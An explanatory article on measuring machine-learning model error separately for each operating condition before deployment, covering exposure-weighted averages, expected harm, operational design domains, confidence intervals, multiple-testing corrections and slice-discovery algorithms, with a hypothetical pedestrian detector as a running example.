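# Measuring model error by operating condition before deployment

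## Why an average error rate can hide dangerous conditions

A model's error rate is the share of cases in which its output is wrong. Developers usually report one number for a whole test set, such as the 2% of pedestrians a detector misses or the 5% of words a speech recogniser gets wrong. That number averages over many circumstances, which users seldom meet in the same proportions as the testers did. Measuring error by operating condition means computing the rate separately for each circumstance that might change it. Testers do this before anyone relies on the model, so that users can learn where it is weak.

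An operating condition is any circumstance of use that can change a model's error, such as light, rain, sensor type, input length or the language a person writes in. In experimental statistics, a factor is a condition that can vary (light), and its levels are the values it takes (day, dusk, night). A slice is the set of test cases that share a condition or a combination of conditions, such as night and rain. Exposure is the share of real use that falls in a given condition. A slice can be large while the exposure is small, or the reverse, and this mismatch causes much of the trouble with averages.

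### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose a tester divides all use of a system into *k* conditions that do not overlap. The average error is then

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*e*ₖ

where *e*ᵢ is the error in condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is the exposure to it, with the exposures adding up to 1. The average over a test set has the same form, except that the weights are the shares of the test set that each slice happens to make up.

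A hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night. Its developers test it on a collection in which 10% of the cases are night cases and find an average miss rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%. A delivery company then buys the detector for vans that meet 40% of their pedestrians at night. The average miss rate for the vans is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%, more than two and a half times the developers' figure, although the detector has not changed. Of every 10,000 pedestrians the vans meet, the detector misses 540, and 480 of those misses (about 89%) happen at night.

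An average error rate also limits the error in any one condition only loosely. If the average error is *E* and a slice makes up a share *w* of the test set, the error in that slice can be as high as *E*/*w*. A buyer who knows only that the average miss rate is 2.1% and that night cases make up 10% of the test set can't rule out a night miss rate of 21%. If a slice makes up only 2% of the cases, its miss rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme case of a test set with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right on every case from A and wrong on every case from B still has an accuracy of 90%.

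Which of two models looks better can depend on the weights. Suppose a second detector misses 3% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. Its average is 3.2% on the developers' test set, which is worse than the first detector's, but 3.8% in the vans, which is well below the first detector's. The two averages are equal when about 22% of the pedestrians are night pedestrians, so a buyer who doesn't know whether the vans' share is above or below that can't use the averages to choose between the detectors.

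For the same reason, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) calls for test cases to appear in proportion to how often they occur in use. A tester who already has the error for each condition can instead keep the old test set and change the weights in the formula. Both methods require knowing the exposures in the right unit. If a van spends 40% of its hours on the road at night but meets only a quarter as many pedestrians per hour then, night accounts for about 14% of the pedestrians, and the average miss rate is roughly 2.6%, not the 5.4% that weighting by hours would give.

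New weights also can't correct a slice whose cases don't represent real use. If every night case in the test set comes from a well-lit city centre, the 12% figure applies only to well-lit city centres at night. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that when selection bias makes data unrepresentative, results for groups of people may be invalid unless the evaluator states how the bias arose. Its proposed remedies include explicit causal assumptions and weighted estimates.

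Real detectors show such gaps. Mahin, Das and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Compared with clear scenes, the score fell by 50 to 63% at night and by at most 3% in fog. YOLO11m, the best detector on clear scenes, found 55% of the people in those scenes and 36% of the people in night scenes.

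The fog result is also an average over four kinds of object. YOLO11m's overall score did not fall in fog, but its score for people fell by 10%. Better scores on trucks and buses offset that drop, though the fog images contained only 23 buses. All of these gaps between conditions may partly reflect differences in streets, cameras and labelling, because the clear scenes came from one dataset and the fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another.

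Error rates are not always higher at night. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a system that combines a camera with lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) missed 0.67% of traffic signs by day and 0.17% at night, with 0.49% overall. Signs are made to be reflective, which probably explains much of the difference. The night figure may also be too low, because a dark sign that the annotators overlooked would not be counted as a miss. The miss rate differed more by road type, at 1.16% on highways and 0.32% in towns. A tester who expected night to be the worst condition and checked only the night results would not have found the higher miss rate on highways.

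### Severity and expected harm

A miss rate counts every miss equally, but a miss at 60 km/h is worse than one at walking pace. To compare conditions by risk, a tester multiplies the error rate in each condition by the average harm per error there, which gives the expected harm per use. A high-risk regime is a range of operating conditions in which the expected harm per use exceeds the limit set for the system.

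Suppose the delivery vans meet half of their night-time pedestrians in car parks and half on fast roads. The detector misses 18% of pedestrians in the car parks, where people stand between parked vehicles, and 6% on the roads, so the night average is still 12%. A miss in a car park counts as one arbitrary unit of harm.

| Condition | Exposure | Miss rate | Harm per miss | Expected harm per pedestrian met | Share of all misses | Share of all harm |
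|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | 1% | 5 | 0.05 | 11% | 10% |
| Night, car parks | 20% | 18% | 1 | 0.18 | 67% | 12% |
| Night, fast roads | 20% | 6% | 20 | 1.20 | 22% | 78% |

The car parks have the highest miss rate and two thirds of the misses, but the fast roads account for nearly four fifths of the harm. If the company's limit is 0.5 units per pedestrian met, the fast roads at night are the only high-risk condition. A team that ranked conditions by error alone would have focused on the car parks.

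Because the limit applies per use, it holds even for conditions the vans rarely encounter. If only one in a thousand of the pedestrians they met were on fast roads at night, those roads would add almost nothing to the company's total harm, yet anyone walking there would face the same 1.2 units. Ranking conditions by total harm can therefore give a different order from ranking them by harm per use. The operator can use total harm to find where an improvement would prevent the most injuries, and harm per use to decide where the vans should not go.

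The severity column is usually the least certain part of this calculation. Error rates can be measured on test cases, but someone has to estimate the harm an error causes from accident records, physics or judgement. That harm also depends on safeguards such as a second sensor or an attentive driver, so a regime can become high-risk when the company removes the driver, even if the model is unchanged. In this example, the ranking is fairly robust, because fast roads remain riskier than car parks as long as a miss on a fast road is more than three times as bad. If the numbers were closer, a realistic range of severity estimates could leave the ranking uncertain.

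### The operational design domain

Engineers of automated vehicles call the conditions a system is meant for its operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, uses the definition from the industry standard SAE J3016, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including limits of environment, geography and time of day. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

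A related standard, ISO 34503, sorts the contents of an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the vehicle will actually meet. Exposure to a condition depends on the target domain. If a vehicle's ODD excludes heavy rain and it is deployed in a city where heavy rain is common, it will have to either stand idle or drive outside its ODD when it falls.

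An ODD states design intent and includes no test results. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes this as a gap in safety assurance: the ODD specifies where a system may operate but not what it must be shown to do there. The vans' ODD could be "paved roads, day and night" and contain the whole high-risk regime. Under guidance from the University of York, developers who can't demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions may have to restrict those conditions further. Excluding the bad condition sets its exposure in the formula to zero.

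Researchers have extended the operational design domain from road vehicles to ships, where the "operational envelope" also includes what the human operators can do. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies it to farm machinery. The idea could also be used for products other than vehicles. For example, the maker of a speech recogniser could state the languages and background noise levels it designed the product for.

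### Who can tell that a condition holds

A restriction works only if a person or system notices that the excluded condition has arrived. Fog is the easy case because the user can see it. A manual can advise drivers not to rely on the detector in fog, and drivers who have read and believed the advice can follow it. Even then, drivers can't see visibility in metres, so if the warning applies only below some visibility threshold, most people will be bad at judging when that threshold has been crossed.

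Sensor noise is different because the driver may not notice it. An overheating camera may produce grainier images for an hour without anyone in the vehicle noticing, and a warning about noisy images in the manual doesn't help a driver who never sees them. Only the system can measure the noise, so the system has to provide the protection, through an alarm, a handover or a stop. The York guidance requires an autonomous vehicle to detect when any of the conditions defining its ODD no longer holds, and then to reach a safe state by either handing control back to a human driver or reaching a condition of minimum risk.

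Some conditions are never recorded. If no field in the data states that a pedestrian was carrying an umbrella, testers can't compute the error rate for pedestrians with umbrellas, and neither a manual nor an alarm will cover them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, call such slices of the data "hidden". To show how badly a model can do on one, they deliberately trained a necktie detector to fail, using photographs of celebrities chosen so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to occur together. Among people without a necktie, the model was right 99.1% of the time overall and 51.9% when the person wore glasses. If the photographs hadn't happened to carry labels for glasses, a tester would have had only the 99.1% figure and no obvious reason to look further.

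That model was built as a demonstration, so it can't show how often hidden slices matter in practice. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) offers some evidence from chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. Recorded details such as a patient's sex reveal a performance gap only if they reflect its main causes, and the paper describes this as uncommon. A method that grouped the images without using those details found larger gaps than grouping by them did. A warning about a hidden condition of this sort can't help until someone has found and named it.

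### Where the practice comes from

Engineers tested machines across a range of conditions long before anyone tested neural networks that way. Military testers call the full range of conditions in which a system has to work its operational envelope. In *Design of Experiments*, guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, planners list the environmental and operational factors they expect to affect performance, choose levels for each, and gather evidence that the system performs "across its operational envelope".

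Machine-learning researchers took up the practice largely out of concern about unequal treatment. In a disaggregated evaluation, testers report performance separately for different groups of people. Barocas and colleagues compare this with the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that clinical trials report results by race, gender and age. Researchers were also already splitting face-recognition results by pose and lighting in the early 2000s. Military planners choose and create their test conditions, whereas machine-learning testers mostly sort data that somebody else has already collected. This difference affects what the results can prove, because the night-time examples in collected data may also come from a different city or a different camera.

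Evidence about error by condition comes in several kinds. Recorded data are cheap and plentiful, but they contain only the conditions that someone happened to capture, and conditions that occurred together are hard to separate. In controlled experiments, on a test track or in simulation, testers set the conditions themselves and can isolate one cause from another, but the setting differs somewhat from real use. Field records from deployed systems show real exposures and consequences but miss errors that nobody noticed. Documents such as manuals, regulations and model cards, in which developers summarise test results, show what users could have known about a weakness. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether users then behave differently. Regulators have begun to ask for several kinds of evidence at once. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)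 reports that the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, require manufacturers to validate their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials and to keep monitoring them after deployment.

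## Measuring error in recorded data when the conditions are labelled

The examples so far assumed that each condition's error rate was known. A tester with recorded data has to estimate it from counts, which are often small, so the estimate can be quite uncertain. The simplest method is to label every test case with its conditions, count the errors in each slice, calculate an uncertainty interval for each error rate, and compare the interval with a limit.

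### Labels, counts and intervals

Labels can come from timestamps, weather records or people who look at the images, but people can't always tell what the conditions were. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets. Two annotators and an arbitrator tried to sort 5,933 images into rainy and non-rainy, but couldn't determine the weather in 1,856 of them, nearly a third. That left 3,800 non-rainy images and 277 rainy ones, with too few in fog or snow to analyse. The rainy group therefore contains only obvious rain, and its error rate may not hold for drizzle.

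With labels in place, the tester counts. Suppose the pedestrian detector from the earlier example has 2,000 test cases, 200 of them at night, and misses 18 pedestrians by day and 24 at night. The night rate is 12%, but another 200 night cases would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval is a common choice for error rates because it behaves well with small counts. For *x* errors in *n* cases, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

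(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The table shows the formula's result for four slices, each compared with a limit of 5%. The 200 night cases include the wet and snowy nights.

| Slice | Misses | Miss rate | 95% Wilson interval | Against a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18 of 1,800 | 1% | 0.6% to 1.6% | Below |
| Night | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8% to 17% | Above |
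| Wet night | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% | Above |
| Snowy night | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% | Undecided |

The ten wet-night cases are enough to show that the detector exceeds the limit, although its error rate remains almost unknown, while 30 snowy-night cases without a miss are too few to show that it is under the limit. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest *e* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 9.5% for 30 cases. The 11% in the table is slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side. To get this bound under 5%, the tester needs 59 cases without a miss.

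Stricter limits require more cases to verify. The delivery company's harm limit allows a miss rate of at most 0.5/20 = 2.5% on fast roads at night. Showing that the model meets this limit requires at least 119 pedestrians in those conditions, with none missed.

Real models make errors, which raises the number again. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates that a slice with a true failure rate of 2% needs 312 cases to have an 80% chance of passing a 5% limit. If the slice makes up 1% of use and the auditor samples use at random, the whole audit needs about 31,200 cases. A random audit of 400 cases would pass the system 85% of the time even if that slice failed 15% of the time and everything else failed 2% of the time. These figures were calculated for an invented system, but the arithmetic applies to any system. An auditor who can pick cases by label can collect the 312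 cases directly from the slice.

All of these numbers depend on the cases being independent, and video frames usually aren't. One pedestrian may appear in twenty consecutive frames, and a detector that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a study of partly hidden pedestrians, had 26 detections of heavily hidden people at 5 to 10 metres, but they came from only 10 people. It therefore calculated its intervals with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies, and it resampled people rather than single detections. Resampling single detections would have made the intervals too narrow.

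Even a bootstrap that accounts for such clusters can produce intervals that are correct less often than intended when there are few clusters. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) checked a set of bootstrap intervals built from 40 clusters. The intervals were meant to all contain their true values at once in 95% of trials, but did so in 91 to 94%. A more conservative method reached 96 to 98%, but in a design with 40 clusters it detected a real ten-point drop only 4% of the time.

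### Testing many slices

Testers rarely examine only four slices. Six factors with three levels each give 18 slices defined by one condition, 135 defined by two and 540 defined by three, or 693 in all. If the model's error were the same under all conditions and a tester checked each slice for a difference at the 5% level, about 35 slices would look different by chance.

Automated slice search makes this worse because it tests thousands of combinations. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) reports an exhaustive search of 30,000 candidate slices of an electricity dataset, which found 317 where the model did significantly worse than average at the 1% level. Chance alone could produce up to about 300 flags among 30,000 tests. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 317 exclude slices nested inside others already flagged. Many of the 317 may be real, but a user can't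 identify which ones from the count alone.

The Bonferroni correction, the crudest option, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 693 tests, a slice counts as different only if chance would produce such a result less than 0.007% of the time. The correction also widens the intervals. The night interval goes from 8–17% to about 6–24%, which is still above the 5% error limit. The wet-night interval becomes 4–80%, which includes the limit, so ten cases are no longer enough to show that the detector fails on wet nights.

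Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer slices. It tests the most extreme slice against 5%/693, the next against 5%/692, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses a bootstrap that accounts for the overlap between slices. Night and wet night, for example, share cases, so their errors rise and fall together, and treating them as separate tests makes the correction stricter than necessary.

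A tester who can accept some false alarms can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. For safety work, a list of twenty suspect conditions that includes one false alarm may be more useful than a list of three certain ones. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines the method with tests of whether each group's gap exceeds a stated tolerance, so a trivial gap doesn't count as a finding just because the slice is large.

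The easiest remedy is to test fewer slices. If the true miss rate were 5%, three or more misses in ten cases would happen 1.2% of the time. That result is significant after a Bonferroni correction for four slices, but not for five. A team can therefore report a failure on wet nights if it listed them as one of four suspects before looking at the data, but not if it found them by searching 693 slices. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for medical-image models, warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Their toolbox lets users set a minimum slice size and a maximum number of combined conditions. It also compares each group only with its opposite, such as wet nights with dry days, which takes far fewer tests than comparing every pair of slices.

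Held-out confirmation is another way to reduce false alarms. The tester searches one half of the data freely, then tests only the shortlisted slices on the other half. Of 35 false alarms, one or two would pass a second test at the 5% level. The second half also gives a fairer error rate, because the worst of 693 slices nearly always looks worse than it is in the data used to find it. All the frames from one drive have to stay in the same half, or the same pedestrian will appear in both. Splitting the data reduces a slice of ten cases to five, so for rare conditions it is better to record new cases.

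### Partial pooling

A tester who has ten wet-night cases and can't get more still knows something about wet nights from the other slices. Partial pooling uses that knowledge. It assumes that the true error rates of related slices scatter around a common average, and it moves each slice's observed rate towards that average, a long way if the slice is small and only slightly if it is large. In the simplest version the estimate is

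*w* × (slice's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (average rate), with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

where *τ* is the spread of true rates between slices and *s* is the standard error of the slice's own rate.

Suppose error rates on the night slices average 12%, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the observed rate on wet nights is 30% from ten cases, the standard error *s* is about 10 points and the weight *w* on the observed rate is about 0.19. The estimate for wet nights is then about 15%, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 24%. With the same observed rate from 200 cases, *w* would be 0.83 and the estimate 27%.

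Statisticians call this kind of model hierarchical. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, uses one to recommend a treatment policy for a subgroup only if the pooled estimate gives a high enough probability of sufficient benefit. A company could use the same rule to decide where a detector may operate. In the wet-night example, the model gives a 99% chance that the miss rate exceeds 5%. Most of that confidence comes from the other night slices, since the model would give a 92% chance from those slices alone.

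Researchers have good evidence that pooling helps on average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates each slice's error partly from the factors that define it, so results from rain by day inform the estimate for rain at night. This was considerably more accurate than calculating each slice separately, especially for small slices, and it gave reliable estimates for some with fewer than 25 cases. But average accuracy is a weak guarantee of safety. *SureMap* (2024), another method for estimating many groups at once, measures its success by the mean absolute error across all groups, and a method can do well on that measure while badly underestimating the error in one unusual group. If rain on a lens at night blinds the camera in a way that neither rain nor darkness does alone, pooling will pull the estimate for wet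 nights below the true 30% and towards 12%. A cautious tester reports the raw count beside the pooled estimate and treats a large gap between them as a reason to collect more data.

### Why a difference between slices isn't an effect

Even with thousands of cases in every slice, a higher error at night doesn't show that darkness causes the increase. Night frames may also contain a larger share of distant pedestrians, who are harder to detect at any hour. Distance would then be a confounder, a variable that differs between slices and itself affects the error. Here are the same invented counts, split by distance.

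| Distance | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 8 of 1,620 (0.5%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Far | 10 of 180 (5.6%) | 22 of 150 (14.7%) |
| All | 18 of 1,800 (1%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

During the day, 10% of the pedestrians are far away, compared with 75% at night. If the night pedestrians had stood at the daytime distances, the night miss rate would have been about 5% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14.7%). Distance therefore explains about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the night and day miss rates. This correction is uncertain because the 4% miss rate for near pedestrians at night is based on 2 misses among 50, with an interval of 1% to 13%.

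Whether to correct depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many pedestrians its vans will miss at night needs the 12%, provided the vans meet people at the same distances as the test cameras did. An engineer deciding whether brighter headlights would help needs the smaller, corrected difference.

In Li and colleagues' results, the miss rate for adults, averaged over the eight detectors, was 18.8% by day and 37.7% at night. The detectors varied widely, with Faster R-CNN going from 4.5% to 7.3% and ALFNet from 26.5% to 65.1%. Most of the night pedestrians came from a collection recorded only at night, so differences in city or camera might account for some of the gap. A partial check is possible with BDD100k, the only one of the four datasets with skin-tone labels, because it includes both day and night images. Among its light-skinned pedestrians, the average miss rate rose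 from 27.3% by day to 47.2% at night, so differences between datasets can't explain the whole gap.

The detectors also missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be because children appear smaller in the images. Correcting for size would shrink the gap, but it would be the wrong correction for anyone asking whether children are in more danger, because children are smaller than adults. Similarly, comparing day and night only among images of equal contrast removes much of the effect of darkness.

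The night figures for children are much less certain, because the published rates imply that the night images contained only 71 labelled children. Faster R-CNN missed 25% of children by day and 34% at night, but the interval for the night figure runs from 24% to 45%, so the detector may not have been worse at detecting children at night.

Matching is the most transparent repair. The tester pairs each case in one slice with the most similar case in the other and compares errors within the pairs. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) did this in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, using images from a driving simulator that records every pedestrian's distance, visibility and size exactly. They measured how well a model traced the outlines of different computer-generated figures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Figures 9 and 23 scored lowest, 0.16 to 0.20 below the best four.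 After matching, figure 9's gap to the best four shrank to between −0.03 and 0.05, so its low score came mostly from where and how it appeared in the scenes. Figure 23's gap remained, at 0.22 to 0.24, which suggests that something about the figure itself was hard for the model. The comparison left out pedestrians the model missed entirely, so it measures the quality of detections and gives little information about misses.

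Regression uses all the cases instead of matched pairs. A logistic regression models the log-odds of a miss as a sum of terms for conditions such as night, distance and occlusion. The coefficient for night then estimates the difference between night and day at equal distance and occlusion. Regression makes better use of small datasets than matching does, but it assumes that night adds the same amount to the log-odds at every distance unless the tester includes an interaction term. It also extrapolates to combinations missing from the data, such as near pedestrians at night, whereas matching would find no pairs there and so reveal the gap.

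Both repairs work only on recorded variables. According to *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026), a difference in observational data can be read as causal if the recorded features block every "backdoor path", meaning every route by which a common cause could link the condition to the error. The tester can't verify this from the data. Statistics also can't separate the effects of conditions that always occurred together. If every night frame had come from one camera and every day frame from another, only new recordings, ideally with randomised variation of conditions, could have separated the effect of darkness from that of the camera. Conditions that only partly coincide can sometimes be separated. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that small pedestrians were often also blurred or low in contrast, but looking at the three properties separately pointed to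 size as the main problem.

Some gaps remain even for the best possible model, because some slices contain harder cases. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* shows that comparing two groups on a common mix of inputs removes the gap if the groups differ only in that mix, but generally not if the same inputs lead to different outcomes in the two groups. The choice of measure can also create a gap. In a test on skin lesions, Sutariya and Petersen found that accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because the share of malignant lesions differed. They found no significant difference when they used a measure that doesn't depend on that share.

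### Choosing frames by risk: the RISC protocol

Rare conditions stay rare in a random sample, so testers with time to inspect only a few hundred frames may prefer to choose those frames deliberately. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol for doing so, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A language model suggests hazardous conditions, and engineers review the list and turn it into slices that software can tag easily. Each slice's weight rises with the severity of a missed hazard, the exposure and the danger that users will over-trust the system, and falls with how easy the condition is to detect. A frame's risk score is the sum of its slices' weights, and the highest-scoring frames form the audit set.

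Hüger tested risk-guided auditing on 1,000 driving frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, using six risk slices: night, pedestrians close to vehicles (a stand-in for occlusion), small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. He compared three audit sets of 200 frames, one chosen at random, one by simple rules of thumb and one by risk score. The main measure, the critical failure discovery rate, is the share of audited frames that belong to at least one risk slice and contain at least one missed pedestrian. It was 34.0% for the random set, 35.0% for the rules of thumb and 98.5% for the risk-guided set.

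Most of that gain comes from how a discovery is defined. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no risk slice and couldn't count as discoveries even if the detector missed everyone in them. A random set could therefore score at most about 37% on average, while every frame in the risk-guided set was eligible. Roughly nine out of ten eligible frames selected at random contained a miss.

The miss rate per pedestrian, by contrast, fell from 95.5% in the random set to 94.7% in the rule-of-thumb set and 87.3% in the risk-guided set, so the detector did slightly better on the frames chosen as dangerous. The risk-guided frames were crowded. The 166 with the small-pedestrian tag contained 2,210 annotated pedestrians, about 13 each, and with so many people in view a weak detector is almost certain to miss at least one. Those frames alone yielded 1,912 missed pedestrians, compared with 1,792 in the whole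 rule-of-thumb set. Risk-guided selection found more misses for the same effort, but the gain was probably far less than threefold.

The tags have a flaw that matters more for safety. Those for small pedestrians, crowds and occlusion came from a detector's output, so a frame in which the detector saw nobody couldn't get any of them. Frames where it missed everyone therefore tended to drop out of both the audit set and the measure. Hüger acknowledges that such tags may share the detector's blind spots, and presents the results as a measure of audit yield, not of robustness. A fairer trial would tag frames from independent annotations, use a detector that finds most pedestrians, and count distinct people missed per hour of inspection.

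The protocol's reporting rule is better supported than its headline number. It requires testers to publish every result and state where a risky slice has too little coverage to support a conclusion. Hüger's own experiment needed this rule because only 2 of the 1,000 frames (0.2%) were tagged as night and 3 as glare. The risk-guided set included both night frames but no glare frames, because frames with small pedestrians had a higher weight than glare frames and were common enough to fill the places. The rules of thumb had picked all three glare frames.

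Hüger doesn't say how many cases are enough, but a tester can work out a minimum from the confidence intervals. If the detector had found everyone in both night frames, the true share of night frames with a miss could still be as high as 78%. For a 5% limit, a slice with fewer than 59 independent cases can't pass even with no errors, so a tester could list every such slice as untested against that limit, whatever its observed error rate.

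## Algorithms that search recorded data for high-error slices

A tester has to choose slices before counting the errors in each one. An expert can list a few conditions likely to cause errors, such as night or rain, but a dataset with 40 yes-or-no attributes contains 79,040 slices defined by three attributes, and many conditions have no label. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that search recorded data for high-error slices nobody thought to list. Some algorithms search combinations of labelled attributes. Others group unlabelled images or texts by similarity and usually leave a person to work out what each group has in common.

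### What the algorithms look for

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem formally. Given a finished model and a set of test cases with known answers, the algorithm has to find a subset *S* such that

average loss in *S* > average loss over all cases + *ε*

and *S* is as coherent as possible. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest version it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. The tester chooses the margin *ε*. The test cases have to be ones the model didn't train on, because large networks fit their training data almost perfectly and make few mistakes there.

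A coherent slice is one that a person can recognise as a single condition. Without this requirement, the problem would be trivial. The pedestrian detector from the earlier example missed 42 of 2,000 pedestrians, and a slice made of those 42 cases has a miss rate of 100%, but it doesn't help predict when the next miss will happen.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines "worse" slightly differently, comparing a slice with the rest of the data instead of with the average. The detector's miss rate of 12% at night is 11 points above its rate on the rest of the data and 9.9 points above its average. With a margin of 10 points, night would count as a high-error slice under *Domino*'s definition but not under Yu and colleagues'.

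### Searching combinations of labelled attributes

If the data are labeled, it is easy to keep slices coherent, because the algorithm considers only those that a short phrase can define, such as "night and rain". The difficulty is the number of possible label combinations.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced SliceFinder, which reports a slice only if it passes two tests. A significance test (Welch's *t*-test) checks that chance is an unlikely explanation for the slice's higher loss, and an effect size checks that the difference is large enough to matter. The effect size is

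*φ* = √2 × (average loss in slice − average loss in rest) / √(variance in slice + variance in rest)

so a value of 1 means that the two groups' losses differ by about one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In Chung and colleagues' example, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall and 0.56 for the 400 or so people with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33.

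SliceFinder starts with slices defined by one attribute, tests the largest first, and adds a second attribute only to slices that didn't qualify on their own. To correct for the number of tests, it keeps a running budget for false alarms that grows after each discovery. The method produces short lists of broad slices, but it can overlook combinations of attributes with high error. In the pedestrian data, the effect size is 0.42 for distant pedestrians and 0.46 for night. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in one experiment, SliceFinder would report both slices without subdividing them. It would therefore never examine distant pedestrians at night, whom the detector misses 14.7% of the time, or wet nights, where the miss rate is 30%.

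Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make this objection and replace the two tests with a single score. For a slice with *m* of the *n* cases, the score is

*α* × (error rate in slice / average error rate − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (*n*/*m* − 1)

The first term raises the score for a high error rate, the second lowers it for a small slice, and *α* sets the balance. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices whose scores are above zero. For the detector's night slice, the relative error is 12%/2.1% = 5.71 and *n*/*m* is 2,000/200 = 10. With *α* = 0.9, the score is 0.9 × 4.71 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.34. The table gives the scores of five slices for two values of *α*.

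| Slice | Misses | Relative error | *n*/*m* | Score, *α* = 0.7 | Score, *α* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 32 of 330 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 1.01 | 2.75 |
| Night | 24 of 200 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 0.60 | 3.34 |
| Far and night | 22 of 150 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 0.49 | 4.15 |
| Far and day | 10 of 180 | 2.6 | 11.1 | −1.88 | 0.47 |
| Wet night | 3 of 10 | 14.3 | 200.0 | −50.40 | −7.94 |

The order of the top three reverses between the two columns, so a tester should try several values of *α* before calling any slice the worst. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two terms as balanced at *α* = 0.5 and list that value as a default. At 0.5, however, the formula simplifies to ½ × (*n*/*m*) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1). That share cannot exceed 1, so no score can exceed zero, and *α* has to be above 0.5 for SliceLine to return anything.

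SliceLine can search exhaustively because adding an attribute to a slice never adds cases or errors. The slice of near pedestrians at night has 50 cases and 2 misses, so any narrower slice inside it has at most 50 cases and 2 misses. With *α* = 0.9, the best score such a slice could reach is about −3.1, so the algorithm can skip all of them without looking at the data. These bounds guarantee that SliceLine finds the top slices under its score, a guarantee SliceFinder lacks. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos repeated the SliceLine experiments, with some help from its authors, and their results matched the published ones. *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates*, by Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm, presents a later version that handles datasets that change between runs.

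The guarantee covers only slices above a minimum size, by default 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. The ten wet-night cases fall below that minimum. More data doesn't necessarily help, because the default minimum for a million cases is 10,000, which would exclude a condition with 9,000 cases even if the model failed in every one.

Both algorithms favour large slices because their designers wanted to help developers improve a model's overall quality. An operator whose harm limit applies to each use also has to find rare conditions, and could do so by lowering the minimum slice size and accepting more false alarms.

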